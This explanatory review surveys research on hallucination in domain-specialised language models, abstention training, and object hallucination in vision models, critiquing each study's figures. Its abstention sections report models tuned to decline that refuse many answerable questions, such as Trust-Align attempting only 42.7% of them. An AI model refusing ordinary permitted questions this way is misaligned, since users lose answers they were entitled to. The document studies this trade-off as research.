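A company that fine-tunes a model on its own subject may accept some loss of general knowledge if the model makes fewer errors about drugs, alloys or the company's own software. The relevant test is therefore whether the specialist model makes fewer errors in its subject than the general model it started from. Recent medical models mostly do better on exam questions than the models they started from. Scientific models have mostly done no better than the models they started from at writing supported text, and they did worse at citing real papers.

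### Seven scientific models and their starting points

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called SciFactCheck, with 500 topics in each of five fields, from engineering to philosophy. Most of the topics came from highly cited survey papers. For each topic, a model wrote a paragraph of about 200 words with no documents to consult, then listed references to support it. The researchers tested 18 models. Fourteen of them form seven pairs, each with a scientific model and the general model it was fine-tuned from.

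Two programs checked the paragraphs claim by claim. OpenFActScore looked for evidence in the survey paper on the topic, and VeriScore looked in Google results. VeriScore was expensive to run, so it covered only three of the seven pairs.

As a group, the scientific models scored worse than the general ones on both measures, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that scientific fine-tuning reduces factual reliability. The overall gap was small, with a median OpenFActScore of 0.632 for scientific models and 0.667 for general ones. The individual pairs in the table are more informative. Each cell gives the general model's result, then the scientific model's. A higher citation score means that more of the references exist.

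| Scientific model (general model) | Claims supported by the survey | Citation score | References per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7B (Tulu 2) | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | 1.1 → 0.2 |
| SciTulu 70B (Tulu 2) | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | 5.1 → 2.1 |
| OpenScholar 8B (Llama 3.1) | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | 9.3 → 5.7 |
| SciLitLLM1.5 7B (Qwen2.5) | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | 8.0 → 5.6 |
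| SciLitLLM1.5 14B (Qwen2.5) | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | 5.7 → 5.5 |
| S1-Base 8B (Qwen3) | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | 12.5 → 5.9 |
| S1-Base 32B (Qwen3) | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | 7.7 → 5.7 |

Support for claims fell by 5 to 7 points in the four pairs that started from Qwen models and hardly changed in the two Tulu pairs. The two programs gave opposite results for OpenScholar, whose claims had less support than Llama 3.1's in the surveys but more in Google results (0.629 against 0.604). OpenScholar is also designed to retrieve papers, so that pair doesn't isolate the effect of training.

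The developers of the four Qwen-based models continued pretraining on scientific papers or textbooks before fine-tuning, while the other three scientific models had only the fine-tuning. So the models trained on the most scientific text lost the most support, which is the opposite of what the under-training explanation would suggest. This is weak evidence, because the models also differ in their starting points, data and training methods, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues didn't control for any of these. Length may also have contributed to the SciLitLLM models' loss, because they wrote shorter paragraphs than their general counterparts and the score penalises short answers. It can't explain the S1-Base models' loss, because they wrote longer paragraphs than their counterparts.

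### Fewer references or more false ones?

The citation score fell in all seven pairs, which makes it the most consistent result in the study. A program looked up each reference in CrossRef, a database of scholarly publications, and accepted it if the title was at least a 90% match. If a model gives n references for a topic and v of them exist, then

P = v / n

R = min(v / 5, 1)

citation score = 2PR / (P + R)

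The 5 is the median number of references across all models and topics. P is the share of a model's references that are real, and R penalises a model for giving fewer than five real ones. A model that gives two references, both real, scores 0.57, while one that gives eight, three of them invented, scores 0.77.

A lower score can therefore mean more invented references or fewer references overall. The SciTulu models gave far fewer references than their general counterparts, so the fall from 0.300 to 0.177 in the 70-billion-weight pair doesn't show that the scientific model invented more. The 7-billion-weight SciTulu gave almost no references of its own and often copied the two examples in the prompt.

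Two of the other pairs are better evidence, and in both the scientific model's references seem less reliable. SciLitLLM1.5 14B gave about as many references as its general counterpart but scored lower. S1-Base 32B gave no references for 304 topics, compared with 3 topics for Qwen3. If those topics scored zero, S1-Base's average on the rest was about 0.26, still well below Qwen3's 0.373.

The program correctly judged whether a title was invented for 90% of the 115 references that a person also checked. Of the 35 references that the manual check found to be real, 10 had nothing to do with the topic, all of them in the arts and humanities.

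### Confident wording

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also report that scientific models are less confident internally but use more assertive wording. They measured internal confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens a model wrote. They measured assertiveness with a program that rates how certain each sentence sounds, on a scale from 1 to 6. For example, "The treatment may reduce symptoms" would rate lower than "The treatment reduces symptoms."

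Their explanation is that a model trained on research papers copies the papers' assertive style without gaining the knowledge behind it. This would be a serious problem for readers who use an answer's tone to judge how far to trust it.

The pairs give little support for it. Only two of the seven scientific models, SciTulu 7B and S1-Base 8B, were both less confident and more assertive than their general counterparts. The three largest scientific models were more confident internally. The overall comparison also included two unusually confident Llama 2 chat models that had no scientific counterpart in the test. Leaving them out removes more than half of the average gap in confidence. The average difference in assertiveness across the seven pairs is about 0.015 on the six-point scale, far too small for a reader to notice.

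Token probability is also a poor measure of a model's confidence in a fact. A model may be confident that a drug lowers blood pressure but split its probability among several wordings. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has established either measure as a test for overclaiming.

### Agreement with experts

The researchers recruited two people per field, each with at least a bachelor's degree in it, to check the programs that verify claims, and gave them 958 claims. The annotators first decided whether a claim was specific enough to check, then whether the evidence supported it. The table gives agreement on the second question as a percentage and as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

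| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 72% | 0.30 |
| VeriScore with the annotators | 69% | 0.27 |
| OpenFActScore with the annotators | 61% | 0.05 |

VeriScore's judgments matched the annotators' almost as well as the annotators' matched each other's, but the annotators were reading the same search results that VeriScore used. Those results weren't always scholarly, and for the arts and humanities, VeriScore's most common source was Facebook.

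OpenFActScore is the only measure of supported claims that covers all seven pairs, but it agreed with the annotators hardly more than chance would predict. Random errors would tend to hide a real difference between two models, but a bias could create a false one. No survey covers its whole subject, so a true but specialised claim may count as unsupported, and a model trained on research papers may make more such claims. The annotators could have tested for this bias, but all the claims they judged came from two general commercial systems, GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar.

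So these scientific models seem to show no clear gain in reliability over their general counterparts. The evidence that they make more false claims is much weaker.

### A company's documentation

Companies often want a model to learn facts that aren't in general models' training data, such as the names of functions in their software. Porwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, using the documentation of Lamini, a software library for building language models. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, which is long out of date, for four passes over 1,260 questions and answers. They used a form of LoRA to train about 1% of the weights.

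When the model answered new questions that closely resembled its training questions, GPT-4 judged about 82% of the answers correct. Nearly half of these included details that weren't in the reference answer, and the model's answers were on average almost twice as long as the references. When the researchers merged pairs of test questions into 38 more complicated ones, the model still got 76% right. One of its wrong answers was that Lamini could process audio and video, although according to the reference answer it was not designed for video.

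Porwal and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned what 39 functions and settings do. For 23 of them, such as "cancel_job", the name makes the purpose clear. The researchers judged that the names of the other 16, such as "test_cache", don't. Only names that passed one test went on to the next.

| Test | Descriptive names | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what it does | 20 of 23 | 3 of 16 |
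| Name it, given a task it performs | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Pick it from a list of similar names | 1 of 9 | not tested |
| Explain how it resembles another company's tool | 0 of 1 | not tested |

The paper reports 0% performance for the last row and for the second test on the less descriptive names. Those figures are based on one function and three names, so they are very weak evidence by themselves. The result for describing functions is better evidence. The model could describe 87% of the functions whose purpose is obvious from the name but only 19% of the others, which suggests that it was mostly inferring the purpose from the name. The third test supports this, since random choices from lists of five would give about two correct answers out of nine.

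Porwal and colleagues didn't run the same tests on Llama 2 before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much the training added. In their second test, the model had to give a name from a description, so some of the failures may be another case of the reversal curse. A larger set of documents that described each function in several ways might have worked better, as it did for the invented biographies. Still, given the gap between 82% and 19%, a company that tests its model only on questions like those in its training set may badly overestimate what the model has learned.

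### Medical models

Medicine has the most comparisons, and the results have improved over time. In 2024, specialist training seemed to achieve very little. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong and Garg (2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models that developers had further pretrained on biomedical text to make them. They chose the best prompt for each model separately. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and statistically tied in the rest.

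Worked examples in this kind of test show every model what format the answer should take. Without them, a medical model trained on questions and answers may do better just because it answers in the right format. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), a related paper, also found little improvement on questions about real clinical notes.

Newer medical models do better on exams. In *Tug of Watts* (2026), fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of Qwen3 14B on a group of medical tests from 74.73% to 81.03%, and most of the other models improved too. *Medmarks* (2026), a large set of medical tests, compared six recent medical models and found that most of the gains held across most of its datasets. Some of these comparisons are unfair. Baichuan-M2, one of the six, works through a problem before it answers, but the general model it was compared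 with, Qwen 2.5 32B, does not, so some of Baichuan-M2's lead may come from reasoning training rather than medical knowledge.

How developers train a medical model also matters. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) found that MedQwen 2.5 7B was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of diagnosis questions, but MediChat-LLaMA 3 scored only 0.59, compared with 0.80 for the general LLaMA 3.1 8B. The paper suggests that medical training may have damaged what MediChat had already learned. But judging by the names, MediChat started from an earlier version of LLaMA, which could account for part of the gap. Medical training also didn't reliably make the models' confidence match their accuracy.

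All of these are measures of accuracy. Two studies measured hallucination directly, and at first sight they contradict each other.

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested seven general models and four medical ones. It counted as hallucinations outputs that were false, inconsistent or unsupported by clinical evidence in a way that could change a medical decision. The median general model gave answers free of hallucination 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model. MedGemma, Google's family of medical models, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

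In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), the MedGemma models had lower hallucination scores than the general Gemma 3 models they came from, by 0.064 for the version with 4 billion weights and 0.020 for the one with 27 billion. The share of relevant facts they gave hardly changed, so they don't seem to have reduced their errors just by leaving out useful facts.

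These results are compatible, because a medical model can hallucinate less than the model it was fine-tuned from and still much more than a stronger general model. The 2025 study compared medical models with general models they didn't come from, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 87.6% without special prompting. The 2026 comparison is the better test of what medical training does, and it found a modest benefit. The comparison with the best general models may be more useful to someone choosing a model today.

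In the 2025 study, physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than gaps in knowledge. Training on more medical text would be unlikely to prevent those hallucinations. Asking models to reason step by step usually reduced hallucination in that study, but the 2026 study found no reduction in the versions of models that reason before answering, so it isn't clear that reasoning reliably helps.

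Commercial products are harder to compare. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on several medical benchmarks than two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The result caused a heated dispute, according to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026). In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer objected that fundamental flaws in the design of the study's first version undermined its conclusions. Either way, the study can't show what medical fine-tuning does, because it didn't compare either tool with the model it was built on.

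### Training on documents or looking them up

A developer can also use retrieval without changing the model's weights. A search program finds passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Porwal and colleagues themselves used this approach to produce reference descriptions of the Lamini functions. They gave the original Llama 2 the relevant questions and answers and asked it for a summary.

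In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), the best-known early comparison of the two methods, Ovadia and colleagues found that giving models the relevant text through retrieval worked better than training them further on it, both for facts they had probably seen before and for entirely new ones. The models had trouble learning new facts from the extra training, though including many paraphrases of each fact could help.

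A newer comparison instead favored fine-tuning over retrieval. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B and the medically fine-tuned MedGemma 4B, each with and without retrieval, on 1,273 questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question three times, and its most common answer counted. Without retrieval, MedGemma got 53.3% right, 6.8 points more than Gemma. Retrieval made no significant difference to either model. MedGemma scored 1.9 points lower with it, a drop that could easily be chance.

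The two studies tested retrieval on very different tasks. Ovadia and colleagues included questions about recent events, where the right passage contains an answer that the model could not have learned. Buskila's passages were explanations written for a different set of medical questions, so they may not have contained the answers to the exam questions. Licensing questions also tend to describe a patient and require the model to combine several facts, and a single passage seldom combines them. Retrieval is therefore likely to help a model more with recalling a company's function names than with making a diagnosis.

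Google also had far more medical data for training MedGemma than most companies have about their own products, so Buskila's result doesn't suggest that a few hundred internal documents would produce a similar gain. The test was multiple choice, so it measured only how often the models picked the right option. It could not show whether retrieval or medical training would make a model less likely to invent a dose when a doctor asks an open question.

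## Whose answers to train on, and when to teach a model to say it does not know

A developer can use a retrieval system to write training answers, but fine-tuning on those answers can make a model less accurate. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found this with biographies, even though a model writes more accurate biographies with the right documents in its prompt than from its weights alone.

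### Accurate answers that the model could not have written

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 to write biographies, using 500 people for training and 183 others for testing. The pretrained model wrote the training biographies itself, from memory in one version and with retrieved documents in another. The fine-tuned models then wrote the test biographies without documents, and a program called FActScore checked each claim against Wikipedia.

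The researchers also tried preference tuning on pairs of biographies of the same person. Either the preferred biography came from retrieval and the rejected one from memory, or both came from memory and the preferred one was more accurate as measured by FActScore.

| Model | Claims supported | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
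| Pretrained, with retrieved documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies from retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference-tuned, both biographies from memory | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preference-tuned, retrieval over memory | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

With supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on the more accurate answers did only about two points worse, which is weak evidence from one small model. The harm from preference tuning was clearer. Wrong claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography, while the number of correct claims barely changed.

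Preference tuning rewards whatever separates the preferred answer from the rejected one. Suppose the preferred biography of Henrike Osterbaan gives her birthplace, the year of her doctorate and the name of her institute, all taken from a document the model doesn't see during training. The model can't easily learn where the details came from, but it can learn that good biographies contain years and institutes. Lin and colleagues likewise blame information that was new to the model, though they didn't rule out other differences between the two kinds of biography, such as style.

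### Ranking the model's own answers

The preference tuning that worked, with both biographies from memory, follows Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them for accuracy, and paired them so that the higher-scoring answer was the preferred one. They then used direct preference optimisation, a form of preference tuning that needs no separate reward model. For each pair, its loss is

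loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)) ] )

Here y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in the probabilities. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

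Tian and colleagues scored answers with FActScore and with a second method that used no reference text. In the second method, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a pretrained Llama model answered it 20 times. If 15 of those answers were "the cello", the claim scored 0.75. The original answer's score was the average over its claims.

In biographies of 59 people who were not in the training set, an ordinarily fine-tuned Llama 2 7B made 12.2 correct and 5.2 wrong claims per biography. Preference tuning with FActScore raised the correct claims to 17.1 and reduced the wrong ones to 2.0. Using the model's own consistency as the score instead reduced wrong claims to 2.1, but correct claims also fell, to 11.3.

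Training on other people's biographies can't have taught the model new facts about these 59 people, so the extra correct claims must mostly come from facts it had already stored. This is another case of practice improving recall. The version without a reference text mainly removed doubtful claims, along with about one correct claim per biography. But on medical questions, it slightly increased the number of wrong claims from the older Llama 1.

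FActScore supplied both the training signal and the test, so a model might have learned to raise its score without becoming more accurate. Human checkers, however, found that the share of correct facts in Llama 1's biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%. A bigger limitation is that all the people were well known and had Wikipedia pages, so the results provide little evidence about long-tail facts, where a model has less to recall.

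### Treating factual requests separately

A chatbot also has to do things like tell stories and explain how to wrap a present, and training for accuracy alone can make it worse at them. Lin and colleagues therefore moved to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 3,200 ordinary instructions with human-written answers. They had a model sort the instructions into those that need facts, such as "Please give me a brief history of coffee", and those that don't. They replaced the human answers with the pretrained model's own for instructions that need facts, and kept the human answers for the rest.

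Lin and colleagues next used preference tuning with two kinds of answer pairs. In the first kind, the preferred answer was the better one in general. In the second, used only for requests that need facts, it was the one with the larger share of correct claims. They discarded a pair of the second kind if its two answers differed much in general quality.

| Llama 2 70B | Claims supported | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
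|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with worked examples | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the mixture | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Human answers, then ordinary preference tuning | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Mixture, then both kinds of pairs | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |
| Meta's own chat version | 33.2% | 23.4 | 43.6 |

The full method produced more correct claims and fewer wrong ones than the ordinary method, so it did more than shorten the answers. A GPT-4 judge rated the two about equally helpful, preferring the full method 51.2% of the time. Some of the gain still came from caution. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, an obscure name, the model trained the ordinary way wrote a detailed answer full of errors, while the model trained with the full method wrote a shorter one.

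Every fine-tuned version still got a larger share of its claims wrong than the pretrained model given worked examples. That model also wrote about half as much as the versions with preference tuning. Ordinary tuning for helpfulness rewards long, detailed answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

In Lin and colleagues' results, the sorting step seems mainly to protect helpfulness, though they call it the key to factual accuracy. Removing it from supervised fine-tuning lowered the share of supported claims only slightly, from 49.5% to 48.4%, but reduced how often the judge preferred the answers from 51.2% to 47.6%.

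### Answers chosen to fit a larger model

Many small open models are trained on the answers of larger ones, which know more. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (Wee and Baghdadi, 2024) tested whether this teaches the small models to guess. The researchers put TriviaQA questions to two Llama models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They kept each model's correct answers as training targets and replaced its wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the smaller model on either its own set or the larger model's, for one to five passes.

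The figures below are averages over the five runs on 17,524 test questions, calculated from the study's counts.

| Source of the training answers | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| The larger model | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

Wrong answers more than doubled, but correct answers rose by the same number, 787, so half of the extra answers were right. Wee and Baghdadi consider their hypothesis confirmed, though the two versions would get the same score on a test that gives a point for each correct answer and deducts one for each error.

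The larger model's set also contained fewer examples of "I don't know", because that model got more questions right, so the small model may simply have learned to decline less often. A cleaner test would give both sets the same number of refusals and change only which questions they go with. The study shows that a small model learns a larger model's willingness to answer, but not that its answers get worse when that willingness is held constant.

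### Cutting uncertain claims or flagging them

Good human answers often mix many details the model knows with a few it doesn't. A developer can remove the unknown details before fine-tuning, as Becker and colleagues did, or keep them and teach the model to mark them as uncertain. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*.

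To find unfamiliar claims, they looked at what else the model might have written at each token of a claim:

token score = P(same meaning) / P(same meaning or contradiction)

claim uncertainty = 1 − (product of the token scores)

For example, when a model writes that Paris has a population of 2 million, it might give a probability of 0.3 to tokens that mean two and 0.3 to other numbers. The score for the number is then 0.5, because tokens that would start a different kind of claim don't count. Wu and colleagues labelled the most uncertain quarter of all claims as unfamiliar.

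Cutting the unfamiliar claims made the fine-tuned models more truthful in all 32 comparisons, across two models, two tests and eight mixtures of training data. The gains ranged from 1 to 21 percentage points. With the full set of specialist questions, the share of true claims in Llama's biographies rose from about 50% to 71%.

Whether the answers became less informative depended on the model. GPT-4o, instructed to ignore truth and judge only informativeness, compared them with a baseline's answers. Llama became less informative in all 16 of its comparisons, while Qwen, the larger model, became more informative in 11 of 16. Cutting may reduce informativeness less when the model already knows most of the material, but two models from different families aren't enough to establish that.

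The flagging method kept the full answers and added a list of uncertain claims at the end. Neither truthfulness nor informativeness changed significantly, but the flags barely help readers find errors. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that the model flagged with the share of true claims that it left unflagged, so random flags would score 50%. The models scored between 50.5% and 55.4%. For example, a model that flagged 30% of its false claims and 20% of its true ones would score 55%.

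The models did somewhat better at flagging claims that were uncertain by the formula above, scoring 57–72%. But even with the measured uncertainty of every claim and the best possible cut-off, the score for spotting false claims rarely passed 65%. The main weakness is therefore that uncertainty is a poor guide to whether a claim is false, because a model may be unfamiliar with a rare fact but familiar with a common mistake.

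### Training a model to decline

Abstention training goes further and replaces whole answers with refusals. According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), developers usually build the examples as Wee and Baghdadi did, pairing each question the model got wrong with a refusal. They can also use preference tuning, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the model's error as the rejected one.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) evaluates abstention training by whether the model still answers the questions it got right before training and declines the others. Refusing a question it used to get right counts as over-refusal.

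Models trained to decline can also refuse many questions they should answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on 1,000 questions, only some of which could be answered from the retrieved documents supplied with them. Trust-Align 7B, a model tuned to decline when its documents don't support an answer, abstained correctly 89.7% of the time, up from 57.0% for the model it was tuned from. But it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions, and its answer accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5%. The 3-billion-weight version had similar results.

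Training had changed how often these models declined to answer, but had not made them much better at telling which questions to decline. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the developers had trained the models for different tasks. But most users' questions also rarely match the training examples.

### Whether refusal carries over to new subjects

The evidence on whether learned abstention transfers is mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) summarises earlier work in which abstention learned from instructions carried over poorly to other subjects and models, and further fine-tuning could weaken or remove it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a better result for a 3-billion-parameter model trained through reinforcement learning to refuse unanswerable questions and state what information was missing. On a question set not used in training, the model refused more unanswerable questions,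 while its accuracy on answerable ones stayed about the same.

Refusal can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to questions it couldn't answer. When the researchers left that instruction out of every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, because it had learned to say "I don't know" only when told to.

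### How reinforcement learning reduced refusals

Reinforcement learning for mathematics usually rewards only a correct final answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how this affects refusals. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on competition problems, then tested them on questions with no answer. Some were mathematics problems with a key number missing. Others, from a set called SelfAware, were factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

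Refusals fell in every model. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct refused 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards. Most of the other refusal rates ended near zero.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which another model, o3-mini, had made by deleting information or making it vague. The model being trained earned 1 point for refusing an unanswerable problem or correctly answering an ordinary one, and 0 otherwise.

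If q is the model's estimate of the chance that a problem is unanswerable, and p is its chance of solving the problem otherwise, the expected rewards are

refusing: q

answering: (1 − q) · p

In ordinary training, every problem has an answer, so q, the probability that no answer exists, is 0 and refusing is never better than answering. Once some problems are unanswerable, refusing is better when q is larger than (1 − q) · p, where p is the probability that the model solves a problem that has an answer. For example, a model that would solve an answerable problem half the time should refuse if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that no answer exists.

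| Model | Refused unanswerable word problems | Refused SelfAware questions | Right on GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

Each cell gives the result of ordinary reinforcement learning, then the result with 10% unanswerable problems. The smallest model learned to refuse only when about 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Larger shares reduced accuracy on solvable problems. With half the problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5 7B's average on them fell from about 55% to 45%.

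The rise on SelfAware suggests that narrow practice in mathematics carried over to factual questions. But all five tests of answerable questions were mathematical. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware, so the model that scored 99% could be refusing many factual questions it can answer. Every training question that Shi and colleagues used also included an instruction to say "I don't know". The study above found no refusals without such an instruction, which is a reason to doubt that this model would refuse without it.

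A question with no answer also differs from one whose answer the model doesn't know. Under this reward, refusing a question that has an answer earns nothing, so a model asked for Osterbaan's birthplace would gain no more by admitting ignorance than by guessing Utrecht. Learning to refuse unanswerable questions may still carry over to questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

*AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of 20 question sets, found the same side effect more widely. Later training as a whole usually improved abstention, but one stage of it, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, made it worse. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites the benchmark as finding that fine-tuning on reasoning worsened abstention by 24%.

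### Do models that know more make up less?

The table separates right answers, wrong answers and the rest, because a single hallucination rate isn't enough to answer this question. All the figures come from the closed-book test run by Artificial Analysis, which revised its questions in 2026. Figures for the original questions come from its March, April and September listings, and those for the revised questions come from its October listing. The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 appear in a newsletter by karozieminski. I calculated the missing shares from the published accuracy, net score and hallucination rate, so they are approximate.

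| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 55% | 22% | 23% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Original | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Revised | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
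| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

A model that knows more can make fewer errors simply because it has fewer questions left to get wrong. On the original questions, Fable 5.1's share of right answers was 10 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's, and its share of wrong answers was 13 points lower. The extra right answers account for most of the drop in wrong ones, since Fable 5.1 declined to answer only slightly more often.

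Knowledge explains none of the difference in error rate between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini answered slightly fewer questions correctly, but its error rate was 15 points lower because it declined to answer more often. On the revised questions, Carbon had less knowledge than Fable 5.1 but made less than a quarter as many errors. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion weights, had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's September listing, at 1%.

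Developers' own figures are consistent with this. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions. Mythos got 60.1% right, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, and was unsure on 12.9%. It answered the remaining 27% wrongly, which is about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right.

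These comparisons can't show which part of training caused the difference, because the companies don't publish enough about their methods. But *AbstentionBench* also found that making models larger had almost no effect on how well they abstained. A model that knows more has fewer questions it could get wrong, but its later training has more influence on whether it guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

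## Images: objects that models expect but that are not there

A model asked to describe a photograph may list objects that the photograph doesn't contain, an error researchers call object hallucination. The model makes this error even though the photograph is part of its input, whereas it has to answer a question about Henrike Osterbaan's birthplace from its weights alone. Models tend to get textual facts wrong when the facts are rare, but the objects they hallucinate in images are mostly common ones.

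A vision-language model joins an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, to an ordinary language model. Developers usually train the two parts separately, then together on pictures with captions, and finally fine-tune the combined model on questions and answers about pictures. The language model learns which objects people tend to mention together, so its answers can depend on those associations as well as on the picture.

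### Asking whether an object is there

An older measure, CHAIR, divides the number of objects a model's captions mention that are not in the images by the number of all objects mentioned. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that CHAIR scores depend heavily on the prompt. When they asked LLaVA, an early open model, for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", its score rose from 10.5% to 18.8% and its captions got longer.

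They therefore introduced a test called POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They took 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a standard collection with labels for 80 kinds of object, and asked six questions about each, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. They chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

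The table shows how often four models wrongly answered "yes" about absent objects, calculated from the study's figures.

| Model | Random objects | Common objects | Usual companions of the visible objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 16% | 31% | 45% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27% | 46% | 50% |
| LLaVA | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 93% | 98% | 98% |

LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to almost everything, so their results are little evidence of which objects models expect. InstructBLIP's results are more informative because it made nearly three times as many errors when asked about objects that usually appear with those in the image as when asked about random objects. Its answers were also consistent with its captions, which mentioned none of the 1,303 objects it had said were absent.

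These models are long out of date, but newer ones make the same kind of error. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several models, including Qwen3-VL 8B, on 5,000 photographs from another collection, Objects365. The models tended to hallucinate more often on Objects365 than on MSCOCO.

### A table without a fork

Suppose a photograph shows a dining table with plates and glasses but no fork, and four in five of the training pictures of dining tables did include one. A model that combined this expectation with what it sees would follow Bayes' rule:

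odds of a fork = (odds before looking) × (probability of the visual evidence with a fork / probability without one)

Before looking at the picture, the model should put the odds of a fork at 4 to 1. If the picture is a little blurred, the evidence might be only three times as likely without a fork as with one. The odds are then 4 × 1/3, or 4 to 3, so the model should still put the chance of a fork at 57%. If one in a thousand training pictures of tables included a surfboard, equally strong evidence against a surfboard would leave its chance at about 0.03%.

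A real model doesn't calculate this explicitly, but the example shows why ruling out an expected object takes stronger evidence. Guessing that the object is there would be right for most blurred pictures of tables but wrong for the unusual ones, and more training on typical tables would not correct those errors.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in pictures that did contain a dining table. In four models, the ten objects that most often accompany tables made up 56–66% of the objects the models falsely named, although they are only an eighth of the 80 kinds of object. This is a correlation, and some of those ten are probably common in pictures of all kinds. A model that mentions people in most of its captions will sometimes mention a person who isn't there when the picture shows a table, even if it has learned no link between people and tables.

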